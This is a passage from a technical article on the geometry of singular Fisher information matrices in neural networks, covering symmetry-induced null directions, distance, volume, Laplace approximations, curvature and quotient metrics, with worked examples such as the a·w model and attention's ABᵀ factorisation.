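where each ξₓᵧ is +1 or −1 at random. The gradient of 2√p is √p∇log p. When we multiply ∇h by its transpose and average over the random signs, the cross terms cancel, and what remains is the sum of p∇log p∇log pᵀ over all inputs and classes, which is the Fisher matrix (summed over inputs instead of averaged). One backward pass gives an unbiased estimate, and its standard deviation is at most a constant multiple of the true value.

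The outer product of a single gradient is useful for estimating the entries of F but not for counting null directions, because it has rank one. An estimate built from k gradients has rank at most k. For the 1,000 images in the first count, the exact Fisher matrix can have rank 9,000. A Monte Carlo estimate with one label per image can have rank at most 1,000, and so can the empirical Fisher, which uses the training labels. In a regression model that fits its data perfectly, every residual is zero, so the empirical Fisher is zero in every direction.

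Sampling errors can add false null directions to an estimate of F but cannot remove real ones. If Fv = 0, then ∇log p·v = 0 for every input and every label to which the model assigns nonzero probability, so any estimate built from those gradients also gives zero along v. Diagonal approximations, which keep only the diagonal entries of F, can remove real null directions. In the a·w model, the diagonal entries are w² and a², so the diagonal matrix is invertible whenever both weights are nonzero, although F itself has a null direction.

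Very small eigenvalues make null directions even harder to count. In a network with sloppy directions, which data constrain only weakly, the eigenvalues may shrink gradually towards zero, with no clear gap for the cut-off. Suppose two tanh units have incoming weights that differ by a small amount δ. The direction v that raises one outgoing weight and lowers the other equally would be null if δ were zero, but here vᵀFv is proportional to δ². For δ = 0.001, it is on the order of 10⁻⁶. With n examples, the standard error of an estimate along v is then at least about 1/√(10⁻⁶n), so reducing it to 0.1 takes on the order of 100 million examples.

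The size of a small eigenvalue also depends on the choice of coordinates. For the model f = wx with E[x²] = 1 and unit noise, F = 1. Using u = 1000w as the parameter changes F to 10⁻⁶, although the model is the same. An exact zero stays zero under any smooth, invertible change of parameters. Rescaling a network within one orbit can also push an eigenvalue across the cut-off and change the measured rank, even though the true rank is constant. It is more reliable to derive an exact null direction from the architecture, as in the table above, and then check that moving along the predicted curve leaves the outputs unchanged up to rounding error.

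## What goes wrong with distance, volume and curvature?

### Distance

The length of a curve θ(t) in the Fisher metric is the integral of √(θ̇ᵀFθ̇), where θ̇ is the velocity dθ/dt. The distance between two settings is the length of the shortest curve between them, or the greatest lower bound of the lengths if there is no shortest curve. If a curve stays within an orbit, θ̇ is a null direction at every point, so the curve has length zero however far the weights move.

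In the a·w model, let s = aw be the slope. Then F = ∇s∇sᵀ, and the length of a curve is the total amount by which s rises and falls along it. The distance between (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) is zero because they are joined by the hyperbola aw = 1, along which the slope is constant. The distance from (1, 1) to (2, 2) is 3, because the slope has to rise from 1 to 4. The shortest curve is not unique. The straight line from (1, 1) to (2, 2) has length 3, but so does a curve that first follows the hyperbola to (10, 0.1) and then raises the slope steadily until it reaches (2, 2).

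A distance that can be zero between different points is called a pseudo-distance. In *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) prove that this distance is zero exactly when some path joins the two settings without changing the network's predictions on the training data. Two settings that compute the same function can still be a positive distance apart. For example, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have slope 1, but every path between them crosses an axis, where the slope is zero, so their distance is 2. Similarly, swapping two of a network's hidden units can produce a copy at a positive distance from the original.

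*A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations* (2022) explains that merging all points at distance zero from each other gives a true metric space. For the a·w model, this space consists of four half-lines, one for each quadrant of the plane, that meet at one point. Two of them represent the positive slopes and two the negative slopes, so the space still contains two copies of every function except zero.

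### Volume

The volume of a region in a curved space is the integral of √det F over the region. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so a single null direction makes it zero. Under a continuous symmetry this happens at every parameter setting, so every region of parameter space has volume zero. Shirodkar therefore removes the exact symmetry directions before calculating Fisher volumes near singular points.

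The Jeffreys prior is a probability density proportional to √det F. Statisticians use it when they have no reason to prefer some parameters to others, because it gives the same probabilities in any coordinates. If √det F is zero everywhere, the prior is undefined, because no constant can make the density integrate to one.

Another is the usual formula for description length, which compares models by how briefly they allow us to encode the data:

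−log p(X|θ̂) + (D/2) log(N/2π) + log ∫√det F dθ.

Here X is the data, θ̂ is the best-fitting setting, D is the number of parameters and N is the number of examples. For a network with a continuous symmetry, the last term is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity, whatever the data. The middle term is also misleading, because it counts two parameters for the a·w model although only the slope affects the predictions.

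An obvious repair is to multiply only the nonzero eigenvalues. This gives a positive number, but the number depends on which of the equivalent weights we use. In the a·w model it is the single nonzero eigenvalue, a² + w², which is fifty times as large at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1). More generally, suppose that r numbers s identify the function locally, that g is the Fisher matrix for s, and that S is the matrix of derivatives of s with respect to the weights. Then F = SᵀgS, and the product of its nonzero eigenvalues is

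det(g) · det(SSᵀ).

The first factor depends only on the function, while the second depends on how sensitive the function is to the weights and changes along an orbit.

Volumes calculated this way can also be infinite. All positive weights with slopes s between 1 and 2 can be written as a = √s·eᵗ and w = √s·e⁻ᵗ, where t is the position along the hyperbola. Then da dw = ds dt, and the volume is the integral of √(2s·cosh 2t) over s from 1 to 2 and all t, which diverges. If the volume is calculated over the slopes instead, it is 1, because the Fisher matrix for the slope is 1. A prior proportional to √(a² + w²) therefore could not be normalised, and it would favour settings in which one weight is huge and the other tiny.

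### A description length based on rank

Sun and Nielsen (2019), in *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning* (the newer title of their paper on lightlike neuromanifolds), use singular semi-Riemannian geometry, which allows a metric to have null directions. At each parameter setting, they split the directions into the null directions, called the radical, and a complement on which F is invertible, called the screen. Many screens are possible, but their dimension is always the rank of F. Sun and Nielsen call this rank, which varies between settings, the local dimensionality.

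To build a complexity measure, they return to the integral that the usual formula approximates, −log ∫p(θ)p(X|θ)dθ. They expand the log-likelihood to second order around θ̂ and give each weight a Gaussian prior with variance σ. After dropping terms that grow with neither N nor D, and combining the rest, the description length is

−log p(X|θ̂) + ½ Σᵢ log(1 + Nσλᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the nonzero eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix at θ̂. Null directions add nothing, and very small eigenvalues add almost nothing. With N = 10,000 and σ = 1, an eigenvalue of 1 adds 4.6 and an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁶ adds 0.005. The middle term of the usual formula adds 3.7 for every parameter. This is how Sun and Nielsen explain why a network with a huge number of parameters can still be a simple model.

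The first strong assumption in the derivation is that the network predicts every training label with near certainty, which makes the Hessian of the loss at θ̂ equal to the Fisher matrix. But for a softmax classifier, the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ goes to zero as the predictions become certain. Unless the Jacobian grows fast enough to compensate, all the λᵢ also go to zero and the penalty disappears.

Sun and Nielsen also ignore third-order terms, assuming that the third derivatives are bounded and N is large. Ignoring these terms is reasonable in directions that the data constrain, where the plausible weights lie within about 1/√N of θ̂. Along a flat direction, more data do not narrow the range of plausible weights. Sun and Nielsen do assume that every weight stays within about 1/√M of θ̂, where M is the network's width, but this limit does not shrink as N grows. They further assume that one coordinate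 system covers the whole parameter space, and that θ̂ stays plausible under the prior as D increases.

The Gaussian prior is not invariant and counts equivalent models more than once. In the a·w model, with N = 10,000 and σ = 1, the penalty is 4.95 at (1, 1) and 6.91 at (10, 0.1), although both settings give the same product. This discrepancy comes from approximating the original integral around one setting of the weights. The integral itself runs over all weights, so it has a single value for a given model and prior.

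Their second measure uses the Jeffreys prior on a smaller set of weights, chosen so that F is invertible on it and its total volume is finite. The penalty is the logarithm of the total volume divided by a weighted volume, in which settings that fit the data worse count less. If the set contains each function exactly once, it doesn't matter which equivalent weights represent the functions. In the a·w model, for example, we could fix w = 1 or require a = w > 0, and slopes between 1 and 2 would have volume 1 either way. Sun and Nielsen suggest building the set by varying only the most sensitive weights, but this may leave out some functions, and the result then depends on which ones. They note that this measure is hard to compute, report no experiments with either measure, and leave open how short descriptions relate to performance on new data.

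### Laplace approximations

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior over the weights with a Gaussian centred on θ̂, whose covariance is the inverse of the curvature there. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) lists an invertible Fisher matrix among the conditions for this approximation, and deep networks among the models for which it is invalid. In each direction that the data constrain, the posterior's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, which adds ½ log N to the complexity penalty. The posterior does not narrow along flat directions, so the true penalty is smaller than ½D log N. Singular learning theory replaces D/2 with a different coefficient, whose local form is called the local learning coefficient.

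In practice, people add a Gaussian prior with precision λ (the inverse of its variance). Let C be the curvature of the negative log-likelihood in the approximation that most implementations use. For Gaussian and softmax outputs it equals N times the Fisher matrix on the training inputs. The logarithm of the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model and prior give to the data, is then approximately

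log p(X|θ̂) − ½ log det(C + λI) + (D/2) log λ − (λ/2)‖θ̂‖².

Each null direction contributes −½ log λ to the second term and ½ log λ to the third. These contributions cancel, so the formula no longer breaks down. But the nonzero eigenvalues of C and the norm ‖θ̂‖ both change along an orbit.

Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, work out the consequences for the model c·ReLU(ax), with positive weights and inputs. A common way to choose λ is to maximise the marginal likelihood. In this model, the maximum is at

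λ* = ½(−κq + √(κ²q² + 4κ)),

where q = a² + c² and κ is the sum of the squared inputs divided by the noise variance. With κ = 100, λ* is 0.499 at a = c = 1 but 0.010 at a = 10, c = 0.1, although both settings compute the same function. The effect on the predictions can be much smaller. If we use the linear approximation to the network around θ̂, the predictive variance at x = 1 differs by only 0.25% between the two settings, because the data mostly determine the slope. With κ = 1, the variances are 0.83 and 1.00. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) notes that a lack of invariance can make the approximation unstable in practice.

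To fix this, Pal and Rai rescale every hidden unit to a standard ratio of incoming to outgoing weights before fitting the Gaussian. Equivalently, we can keep the original weights and replace λI with a matrix that transforms as C does. They prove that the marginal likelihood, the chosen λ and the variance of the linearised predictions are then the same for all rescaled versions of a network. The result still depends on the standard ratio. For a slope of 4, equal weights give q = 8, while a = 1 and c = 4 give q = 17. They choose the ratio by maximising the marginal likelihood too. The method handles only ReLU rescaling, not the other continuous symmetries.

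This does not contradict *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023), which argues that the Laplace marginal likelihood is invariant under any invertible change of coordinates. The invariance holds only if we transform the whole calculation, including the prior. If we move the weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) but leave the prior unchanged, we are doing a different calculation. Pal and Rai restore the invariance by moving the prior along with the weights.

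Roy and colleagues study networks sampled from the Gaussian. Along a null direction, the Gaussian's variance is 1/λ, which comes entirely from the prior. Samples move along this direction in a straight line, so they leave the orbit where it curves. In the a·w model at (1, 1) with λ = 0.01, one standard deviation along the null direction is 10, and moving that far changes the slope from 1 to −49. Such samples fit the training data badly. If we replace the network with its linear approximation around θ̂, moving along null directions doesn't change the training predictions, which explains why this cruder approximation works better.

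They also propose sampling with the real network by taking many small random steps. They recompute the null directions at each step and move only in the other directions. In their tests, this gave 98.7% accuracy on MNIST, against 92.6% for the linearised method and 14.6% for ordinary sampling. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the figures were 90.5%, 86.3% and 71.7%. Ordinary sampling had the lowest calibration error on CIFAR-10, though, which means its confidence was closest to its accuracy. All the methods used the same prior precision, so we can't tell how they would compare if each had its own best value.

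This sampler is only approximately invariant. Roy and colleagues omit a term that involves derivatives of the metric because it takes a lot of computation. Without it, each step in the a·w model shifts the slope on average by an amount proportional to aw/(a² + w²)², which differs between equivalent weights. They also note that the diagonal and block-diagonal approximations common in large networks break the invariance.

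Other methods bend the Gaussian to follow the shape of the loss. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) uses an approach by Bergamin and colleagues, in which samples follow geodesics (the curved-space equivalent of straight lines) on the graph of the loss L. The metric on this graph is I + ∇L∇Lᵀ, which is always invertible. But the identity term depends on how the weights are scaled, so the metric does not treat equivalent weights alike. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (David, 2025) models the posterior as a tube along a low-loss valley created by symmetries. The prior determines the spread along the valley, and the data determine the spread across it. On ResNet-18, an image classifier, this method was at least as well calibrated as an ensemble of separately trained networks, with a fifth as much training.

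### What the data can still estimate

The Cramér–Rao bound fares better than volume does. Suppose an estimator T of some quantity q(θ) is unbiased, so that E[T] = q(θ) for every θ. If we differentiate both sides along a direction v, we get

E[T(∇log p·v)] = ∇q·v.

A quantity q can have an unbiased estimator with finite variance only if it stays constant to first order along every null direction v, because ∇log p·v = 0 forces ∇q·v = 0. In the a·w model, the slope aw meets this condition, but a and w individually do not. *An Interpretation of the Moore-Penrose Generalized Inverse of a Singular Fisher Information Matrix* (Li and Yeh, 2011) proves the corresponding result for the full parameter vector, which has no unbiased estimator when F is singular.

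For the quantities that qualify, the variance of an unbiased estimator from n examples is at least

(1/n) ∇qᵀF⁺∇q,

where F⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zeros alone. For the slope, F⁺ = ∇s∇sᵀ/‖∇s‖⁴, so the bound is 1/n at every setting except the origin. This is also the bound for a model with the slope as its only parameter. The sensitivity of the slope to the weights cancels here, whereas it did not cancel in the product of the eigenvalues. Jost, Lê and Schwachhöfer (2017), in *The Cramér-Rao inequality on singular statistical models I*, extend the inequality to singular models in general, including infinite-dimensional ones. They use a reduced Fisher metric that ignores null directions, and restrict the inequality to a class of "visible" functions.

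We can get separate bounds for a and w by adding a constraint, but the bounds depend on which constraint we choose. At (1, 1), fixing w = 1 gives a bound of 1/n for a and zero for w, a total of 1/n. Requiring a = w gives 1/(4n) for each, a total of 1/(2n). *Cramér–Rao Bounds for Blind Multichannel Estimation* (De Carvalho and Slock, 2017) shows that the pseudo-inverse gives the lowest total among constraints that remove no more freedom than necessary. Here its diagonal entries add up to ½, which also gives 1/(2n). Each bound describes how well we could estimate the weights if we knew that its constraint held, but we cannot determine from the data whether it does.

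### Curvature needs a connection

To calculate curvature, we need a rule for comparing directions at neighbouring points, called a connection. An ordinary metric g has exactly one connection that preserves lengths and has no torsion, or twisting. This is the Levi-Civita connection, and its coefficients are the Christoffel symbols:

Γᵏᵢⱼ = ½ Σₗ (g⁻¹)ₖₗ (∂ᵢgⱼₗ + ∂ⱼgᵢₗ − ∂ₗgᵢⱼ).

If g is a singular Fisher matrix, g⁻¹ does not exist. The best we can do is multiply both sides by g and look for symbols that satisfy the resulting equations. In the a·w model, the two symbols with lower indices a and w have to satisfy only one equation away from the origin:

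wΓᵃ + aΓʷ = 1.

When the weights are nonzero, (1/w, 0) and (0, 1/a) are both solutions, and adding any multiple of the null direction (a, −w) to either gives another solution. The metric therefore does not determine a unique connection. The smallest solution has length 1/√(a² + w²), which grows without limit near the origin, where the rank of F drops.

Where the rank of F is constant, nearby equivalent weights form smooth families, as in the proof of Rothenberg's theorem. We can avoid the problem there by treating each family as a single point, which means working with functions instead of weights. F is the pullback of an ordinary, invertible metric on the space of these points. That metric has a unique Levi-Civita connection, and its curvature is the same for all weights in a family. In the a·w model the functions form a line, which has no curvature.

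### Curvature where the rank drops

A single hidden unit is enough to show how the curvature of the function space can diverge. Let the output be a·ψ_w(x) plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, where ψ_w is a feature with n parameters w and a is its output weight. Suppose also that E[ψ_w²] = 1 for every w. The derivatives of the output are ψ_w with respect to a, and a·∂ᵢψ_w with respect to the i-th feature parameter, so the entries of F are

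- F_aa = E[ψ_w²] = 1;
- F_ai = a·E[ψ_w ∂ᵢψ_w] = (a/2)·∂ᵢE[ψ_w²] = 0;
- F_ij = a²·E[∂ᵢψ_w ∂ⱼψ_w] = a²h_ij,

where h is the metric on the features alone. A small step therefore has squared length

da² + a²h.

This is the metric of a cone, with a as the distance from the tip. If h is invertible, F has rank n + 1 away from the tip. At the tip, where a = 0 and the feature no longer affects the output, F has rank 1.

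We can find the curvature by fixing a. The settings with that value of a form a copy of the feature space with all lengths multiplied by a, so the copy's curvature is that of h divided by a². The copy also bends inside the cone, as the surface of a ball bends inside ordinary space. To get the curvature of the cone itself, we have to subtract the effect of this bending, which is 1/a² for every plane of feature directions. Planes that contain the a direction are flat. The scalar curvature is the sum of the curvatures over ordered pairs of perpendicular directions, and there are n(n − 1) such pairs among the features. The result is

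R = (R_h − n(n − 1))/a²,

where R_h is the scalar curvature of h.

For n = 2 and flat h, R = −2/a², which is −200 at a = 0.1 and −20,000 at a = 0.01. One feature of this kind, for four independent standard Gaussian inputs, is

ψ_w = (x₁cos w₁ + x₂sin w₁ + x₃cos w₂ + x₄sin w₂)/√2.

Its metric h is half the identity matrix. The predictions remain smooth as a approaches zero, but the curvature is of order 1/a². Curvature has units of one over length squared, so the function space looks flat only over distances much smaller than a.

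A drop in rank does not always make the curvature diverge. With one feature parameter, R is zero everywhere except at the tip, where it is undefined, just as a paper cone is flat apart from its point. Another exception is the linear model ψ_w = w·x, where w is a unit vector with two or more components and the inputs are independent with mean zero and variance 1. Here h is the metric of a unit sphere, R_h equals n(n − 1), and R is zero. The functions a(w·x) are all the linear functions, which form a flat space, and F loses rank at a = 0 for the same reason that polar coordinates fail at the origin.

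Shirodkar proves a limit on how fast curvature can grow in a related case, where the KL divergence from the singular point grows like t²ᵏ with distance t, for k at least 2, so the Fisher information in the direction of movement is proportional to t²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾. Under some regularity conditions, a plane spanned by this direction and one in which F stays positive has curvature of at most order t⁻²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾. Shirodkar's example with k = 2 is a Gaussian with three outputs whose mean is (t² + w², w, tw). Along w = 0 its curvature is −1/(4t²(1 + t²)²), or about −24.5 at t = 0.1 and −2,500 at t = 0.01. The limit does not cover the cone, because the cone's curvature is in planes spanned by two feature directions that both become null at the tip.

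The function space has no tangent space at the tip unless the cone is flat there, as in the linear model. A tangent space is the flat approximation that defines directions at a point. *Towards Modeling and Resolving Singular Parameter Spaces using Stratifolds* (2021) reports experiments on two cones that share a tip. When training started on one cone and the true parameters were on the other, the parameters got stuck at the tip.

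## How is a quotient built, and what metric does it carry?

The a·w model became well behaved once we described it by its slope instead of its two weights. A quotient does the same for other models with continuous symmetries. It treats each orbit as a single point, so moving along an orbit doesn't change the point.

### From a group to a smooth space

A group G acts on the parameter space Θ when each element g sends every setting θ to a setting g·θ, the identity sends each setting to itself, and applying h and then g is the same as applying the product gh. In the a·w model, g is a positive number and g·(a, w) = (ga, w/g). The quotient Θ/G is the set of orbits, and the quotient map q sends each setting to its orbit.

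We can form this set for any group, but a metric needs a smooth space to live on. A standard theorem in differential geometry provides one if the action is smooth and meets two further conditions:

- it is free, meaning that only the identity sends any setting to itself;
- it is proper, meaning that if settings θₙ converge and their images gₙ·θₙ also converge, then some subsequence of the gₙ converges to an element of G.

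The quotient is then a smooth manifold of dimension dim Θ − dim G. The map q is smooth too, and every direction in the quotient is the image of some direction in Θ.

Freeness gives every orbit the same dimension as G, and properness keeps different orbits apart. The a·w model meets neither condition. The action is not free at the origin, because every g sends (0, 0) to itself. Removing the origin makes the action free but still not proper. If θₙ = (1/n, 1) and gₙ = n, then gₙ·θₙ = (1, 1/n). The settings converge to (0, 1) and their images to (1, 0), but gₙ grows without limit. The points (0, 1) and (1, 0) lie on two different orbits, each half of an axis. Every orbit with a small positive slope passes close to both, so no continuous function on the quotient can take different values on them.

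Removing both axes solves the problem. When a and w are nonzero, g is the ratio of the new a to the old one, so it converges whenever the settings do. In the quotient, each open quadrant becomes a half-line with the slope s = aw as its coordinate. Parameters where the action behaves this well are often called the regular set, and most results about quotients hold only there.

Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, construct the quotient for networks Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x) with one hidden layer. Their group consists of rescalings and permutations of the hidden units. Their theorem assumes only that the action is "locally free", which means that every element close to the identity, except the identity itself, moves every setting of the weights. This assumption is too weak in general. For example, the group {1, −1} acts on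 a line by changing signs, and this action is proper and locally free, but the quotient is a half-line with an end point. The theorem's conclusion still holds on their regular set, because they also require every null direction there to come from a symmetry. This requirement excludes settings that have units with zero weights or pairs of units whose incoming weights point the same way. In the remaining settings, every combination of rescaling and permutation other than the identity changes the weights.

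### Vertical and horizontal directions

The vertical directions at θ are those tangent to its orbit. They are exactly the directions that the derivative dq sends to zero, and under a free action they form a space V of dimension dim G. The horizontal directions form a complement H to V, so every parameter direction splits uniquely into a vertical and a horizontal part. Each direction ξ in the quotient then has exactly one horizontal lift at θ, the vector u in H with dq(u) = ξ.

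The group determines V but not H. In the a·w model, V consists of the multiples of (a, −w), and dq sends (ȧ, ẇ) to wȧ + aẇ. Here are three ways to lift a unit increase in the slope:

- (w, a)/(a² + w²), which is perpendicular to the orbit;
- (1/w, 0), which changes only a;
- (1/(2w), 1/(2a)), which changes both weights by the same percentage.

Any two of them differ by a multiple of (a, −w), so they have the same first-order effect on the predictions. Dong and Cheng prove more generally that when the vertical directions are exactly the null directions, only the horizontal part of a parameter's velocity changes the outputs.

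### Why the Fisher metric descends

To measure a direction ξ in the quotient, choose any parameter vector u with dq(u) = ξ and set

F̄(ξ, ξ) = uᵀF(θ)u.

This defines a metric on the quotient only if the result does not depend on which vector u and which setting θ on the orbit we chose.

The value uᵀFu does not depend on the choice of u. Any other vector with the same image is u + v for some vertical v. Vertical vectors are symmetry directions, which are null, so Fv = 0 and (u + v)ᵀF(u + v) = uᵀFu.

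For the choice of θ, let Dg be the derivative of the map that sends θ to g·θ. The model gives the same output distribution at θ and g·θ, and the same one at θ + εu and g·(θ + εu), so the KL divergence between the first member of each pair equals the divergence between the second members:

KL(θ, θ + εu) = KL(g·θ, g·(θ + εu)).

Comparing the terms in ε² gives

uᵀF(θ)u = (Dg u)ᵀF(g·θ)(Dg u).

Since q takes the same value at θ and g·θ, the vector Dg u also has image ξ. So we get the same number wherever we start on the orbit. The same argument works for the inner product of two different directions. F̄ is smooth because, near any orbit, we can smoothly choose one setting from each orbit.

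F̄ is positive definite, and so an ordinary metric with no null directions, if and only if the null space of F equals V. This is because F has no negative eigenvalues, so F̄(ξ, ξ) = 0 exactly when Fu = 0, while ξ = 0 exactly when u is vertical. Any null direction of F outside V gives a null direction of F̄.

When the condition holds everywhere, F̄ is an ordinary metric, so distance, volume and curvature can be defined in the usual way. *Quantum Natural Gradient on Quotient Spaces* (2026) uses the same construction for the quantum Fisher matrix, which measures how quickly a quantum state changes with the parameters that prepare it. There, a matrix is "basic" if it passes to the quotient, and also "faithful" if its null space contains only orbit directions. When applying the method to a network, most of the work is checking faithfulness, since basicness follows from the symmetry.

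### A metric inherited from the weights

A quotient can also get its metric from a positive definite metric on the weights, and people often confuse this construction with the first. Here H is the set of directions perpendicular to the orbit, and the length of ξ is the length of its horizontal lift, which is the shortest parameter change that produces ξ. This metric measures how far the weights must move, whereas F̄ measures how much the predictions change.

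Unlike the descended Fisher metric, the inherited metric requires a choice of horizontal space H. This choice must be invariant, meaning that the derivative Dg of each symmetry g maps horizontal vectors to horizontal vectors and preserves their lengths. Otherwise, the same change of function would have different lengths at two equivalent parameter settings.

The Euclidean metric is not invariant under rescaling. In the a·w model, the shortest step that raises the slope by a small amount δ has length δ/√(a² + w²), which is 0.71δ at (1, 1) and 0.10δ at (10, 0.1). Rescaling also does not preserve horizontal directions, which are those perpendicular to the orbit. At the point (1, 1), the horizontal direction is (1, 1). Rescaling with g = 10 moves the point to (10, 0.1) and turns the direction into (10, 0.1), which is about one degree from the orbit's direction there, (10, −0.1).

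An invariant alternative is da²/a² + dw²/w², which measures relative changes. Multiplying a by g multiplies da by g as well, so da/a stays the same. In this metric the horizontal lift changes both weights by the same percentage. Raising the slope by ds takes a relative change of ds/(2s) in each weight, so the inherited metric is

2(ds/(2s))² = ds²/(2s²),

while the Fisher metric on the same quotient is ds². Slopes 1 and 4 are 3 apart in the Fisher metric and 0.98 apart in the inherited one. Slopes 0.001 and 0.004 are only 0.003 apart in the Fisher metric, but still 0.98 apart in the inherited metric, which also puts slope zero infinitely far away. Both are legitimate metrics on the half-line, and neither is an approximation to the other.

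For a matrix factor A with independent columns, where the symmetry replaces A by AM for an invertible M, the corresponding choice is

tr((AᵀA)⁻¹ dAᵀdA).

The metric tr((AᵀA)⁻¹dAᵀdA) is unchanged when A becomes AM and dA becomes dA M, for any fixed invertible matrix M. The factor (AᵀA)⁻¹ becomes M⁻¹(AᵀA)⁻¹M⁻ᵀ, and dAᵀdA becomes MᵀdAᵀdA M. In their product, M⁻ᵀ cancels Mᵀ, and the remaining M⁻¹ and M cancel inside the trace. For a product ABᵀ, where B changes to BM⁻ᵀ, we add the same expression for B. If A and B are one-by-one matrices, the sum is da²/a² + db²/b².

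Dong and Cheng define their horizontal space H by Euclidean perpendicularity, although their theorem on the quotient metric assumes an invariant metric. This does not affect their quotient metric, because it is the descended Fisher metric for Gaussian outputs, and any complement to the vertical space gives the same value. The choice can matter for quantities that depend on H or on Euclidean lengths. Shirodkar shows that gradient descent corresponds to a gradient flow on the quotient if the metric on the weights is invariant. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore argue that existing measures of sharpness fail for transformers because of the symmetries of attention.

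Rotations do preserve Euclidean lengths, so one option is to restrict the weights until only rotations remain. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) studies attention with query and key matrices whose r columns are orthonormal, which means perpendicular and of length one. Rotating the columns of both matrices by the same r×r orthogonal matrix keeps their product, and this is the only continuous redundancy left. (The restriction also removes some functions, since such a product has all its nonzero singular values equal to 1.)

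The group can include shared rotations of the two matrices but not separate ones, because rotating one matrix alone changes the attention scores. Dividing by separate rotations would keep only the space that each matrix's columns span. In an image model with columns of length 128 and r = 16, the measured gradient had no component along the shared rotations and a 23.8% component along the separate ones. The correct quotient has 3,704 dimensions, while dividing by separate rotations leaves 3,584. Moving along the 120 missing dimensions changes the function, so an optimiser that discarded them would lose part of the gradient. A group that is too large is therefore worse than one that is too small, which leaves some null directions in place but still lets F descend to the quotient.

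### Checking the null space in three models

We can test a proposed quotient by counting dimensions. If the group's orbit has fewer dimensions than the null space of F, the group does not account for every null direction. The counts in the table assume inputs varied enough to reveal every change in the function.

| Model | Parameters | Orbit dimension | Null directions | Quotient dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
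| a·w, both weights nonzero | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quadratic network, 2 units and 2 inputs, rescalings only | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| The same network, with rotations added | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| ABᵀ with 3×2 factors of rank 2 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| ABᵀ with 3×2 factors of rank 1 | 12 | 3 | 7 | not smooth |

The a·w model passes the test. Its quotient has coordinate s and metric ds², which matches the Fisher matrix of 1 that we found by treating the slope as the only parameter.

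#### The quadratic network

Dong and Cheng's main example squares the input to each hidden unit:

f(x) = Σ aᵢ(wᵢ·x)² = xᵀQx, with Q = Σ aᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ.

The function depends on the weights only through the symmetric matrix Q, and different matrices give different functions. With unit Gaussian noise, the squared length of a small change dQ is E[(xᵀdQ x)²]. If the d inputs are independent standard Gaussians, this equals

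2‖dQ‖² + (tr dQ)²,

where ‖dQ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It is zero only when dQ is zero, so the metric on these functions is positive definite.

Dong and Cheng treat Q as the coordinate of the quotient by rescalings and permutations. This is correct locally for one hidden unit, because removing one rescaling direction from d + 1 parameters leaves d dimensions, the same as the space of matrices awwᵀ. With two or more units, the quotient has more dimensions than the space of Q. For example, take two inputs, a₁ = a₂ = 1, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), so that f = x₁² + x₂². Rotating both weight vectors by the same angle leaves f unchanged, because f is the squared length of x, which is the same in any rotated coordinates. Rescaling and reordering the units cannot produce that rotation unless the angle is a multiple of 90°.

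In general, with m ≤ d units, nonzero aᵢ and independent wᵢ, the null space has m(m + 1)/2 dimensions, and rescaling accounts for only m of them. Dong and Cheng's regular set contains only points with no null directions beyond those of their group, so it is empty for this network whenever m is at least 2.

We can repair the example by using a larger group than rescalings and permutations. If every aᵢ is positive, we can rescale the units until each aᵢ is 1 and put the vectors wᵢ into the columns of a matrix W. Then Q = WWᵀ, and replacing W by WR for any orthogonal m×m matrix R keeps Q the same. These rotations account for the missing m(m − 1)/2 directions. (If some aᵢ are negative, transformations that preserve a difference of squares replace the rotations, and the count is the same.) Dividing by both the rescalings and the rotations leaves exactly the information in Q. A ReLU network with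 one hidden layer typically has no such extra rotations, because the individual units can be identified from its creases.

#### The product ABᵀ

Let A and B be d×k matrices with C = ABᵀ, as in the query–key part of an attention head. For any invertible k×k matrix M, the pair (AM, BM⁻ᵀ) gives the same C. With d = 3 and k = 2, A and B have 12 parameters in total, and M has 4 free entries.

Suppose A and B both have rank 2, so each has independent columns. The action is free because AM = A then forces M to be the identity. It is proper because we can recover M from A and AM, and M⁻¹ from B and BM⁻ᵀ, by continuous formulas. So if these four matrices converge to limits of rank 2, M converges to an invertible matrix.

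The quotient has 12 − 4 = 8 dimensions. Counting from C gives the same number, because C is a 3×3 matrix of rank 2 and its nine entries satisfy one equation, det C = 0. *Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More and colleagues, 2026) proves that for factors of full rank, the null space of the map to C consists of exactly the k² symmetry directions, which leaves 2dk − k² dimensions.

The metric on this space depends on what the model does with C. For a linear network y = Cx with unit noise and uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, it is the sum of the squared entries of dC. In the attention model that Varadarajan and colleagues study, each token i has a feature vector hᵢ and attends to a random token J with probability equal to the attention weight. The squared length of dC is then

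(1/k) E[ Var(hᵢᵀ dC h_J) ],

with the variance taken over J and the average over contexts and tokens i. The variance, like softmax, ignores constant shifts of a token's scores. For this metric to be positive definite, no nonzero dC may produce only such constant shifts. Varadarajan and colleagues make this an explicit assumption about the data and the encoder, and stress that we cannot infer it from the architecture.

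#### Where the same product fails

Now let C have rank 1, with second columns equal to zero, so that A = [α, 0] and B = [β, 0]. To first order, changes in A and B alter C by

ΔA₁βᵀ + αΔB₁ᵀ,

where ΔA₁ and ΔB₁ are the changes in the first columns. The changes in the second columns do not appear, so all 6 of their entries give null directions. One more comes from raising the first column of A by tα and lowering that of B by tβ. The null space therefore has dimension 7.

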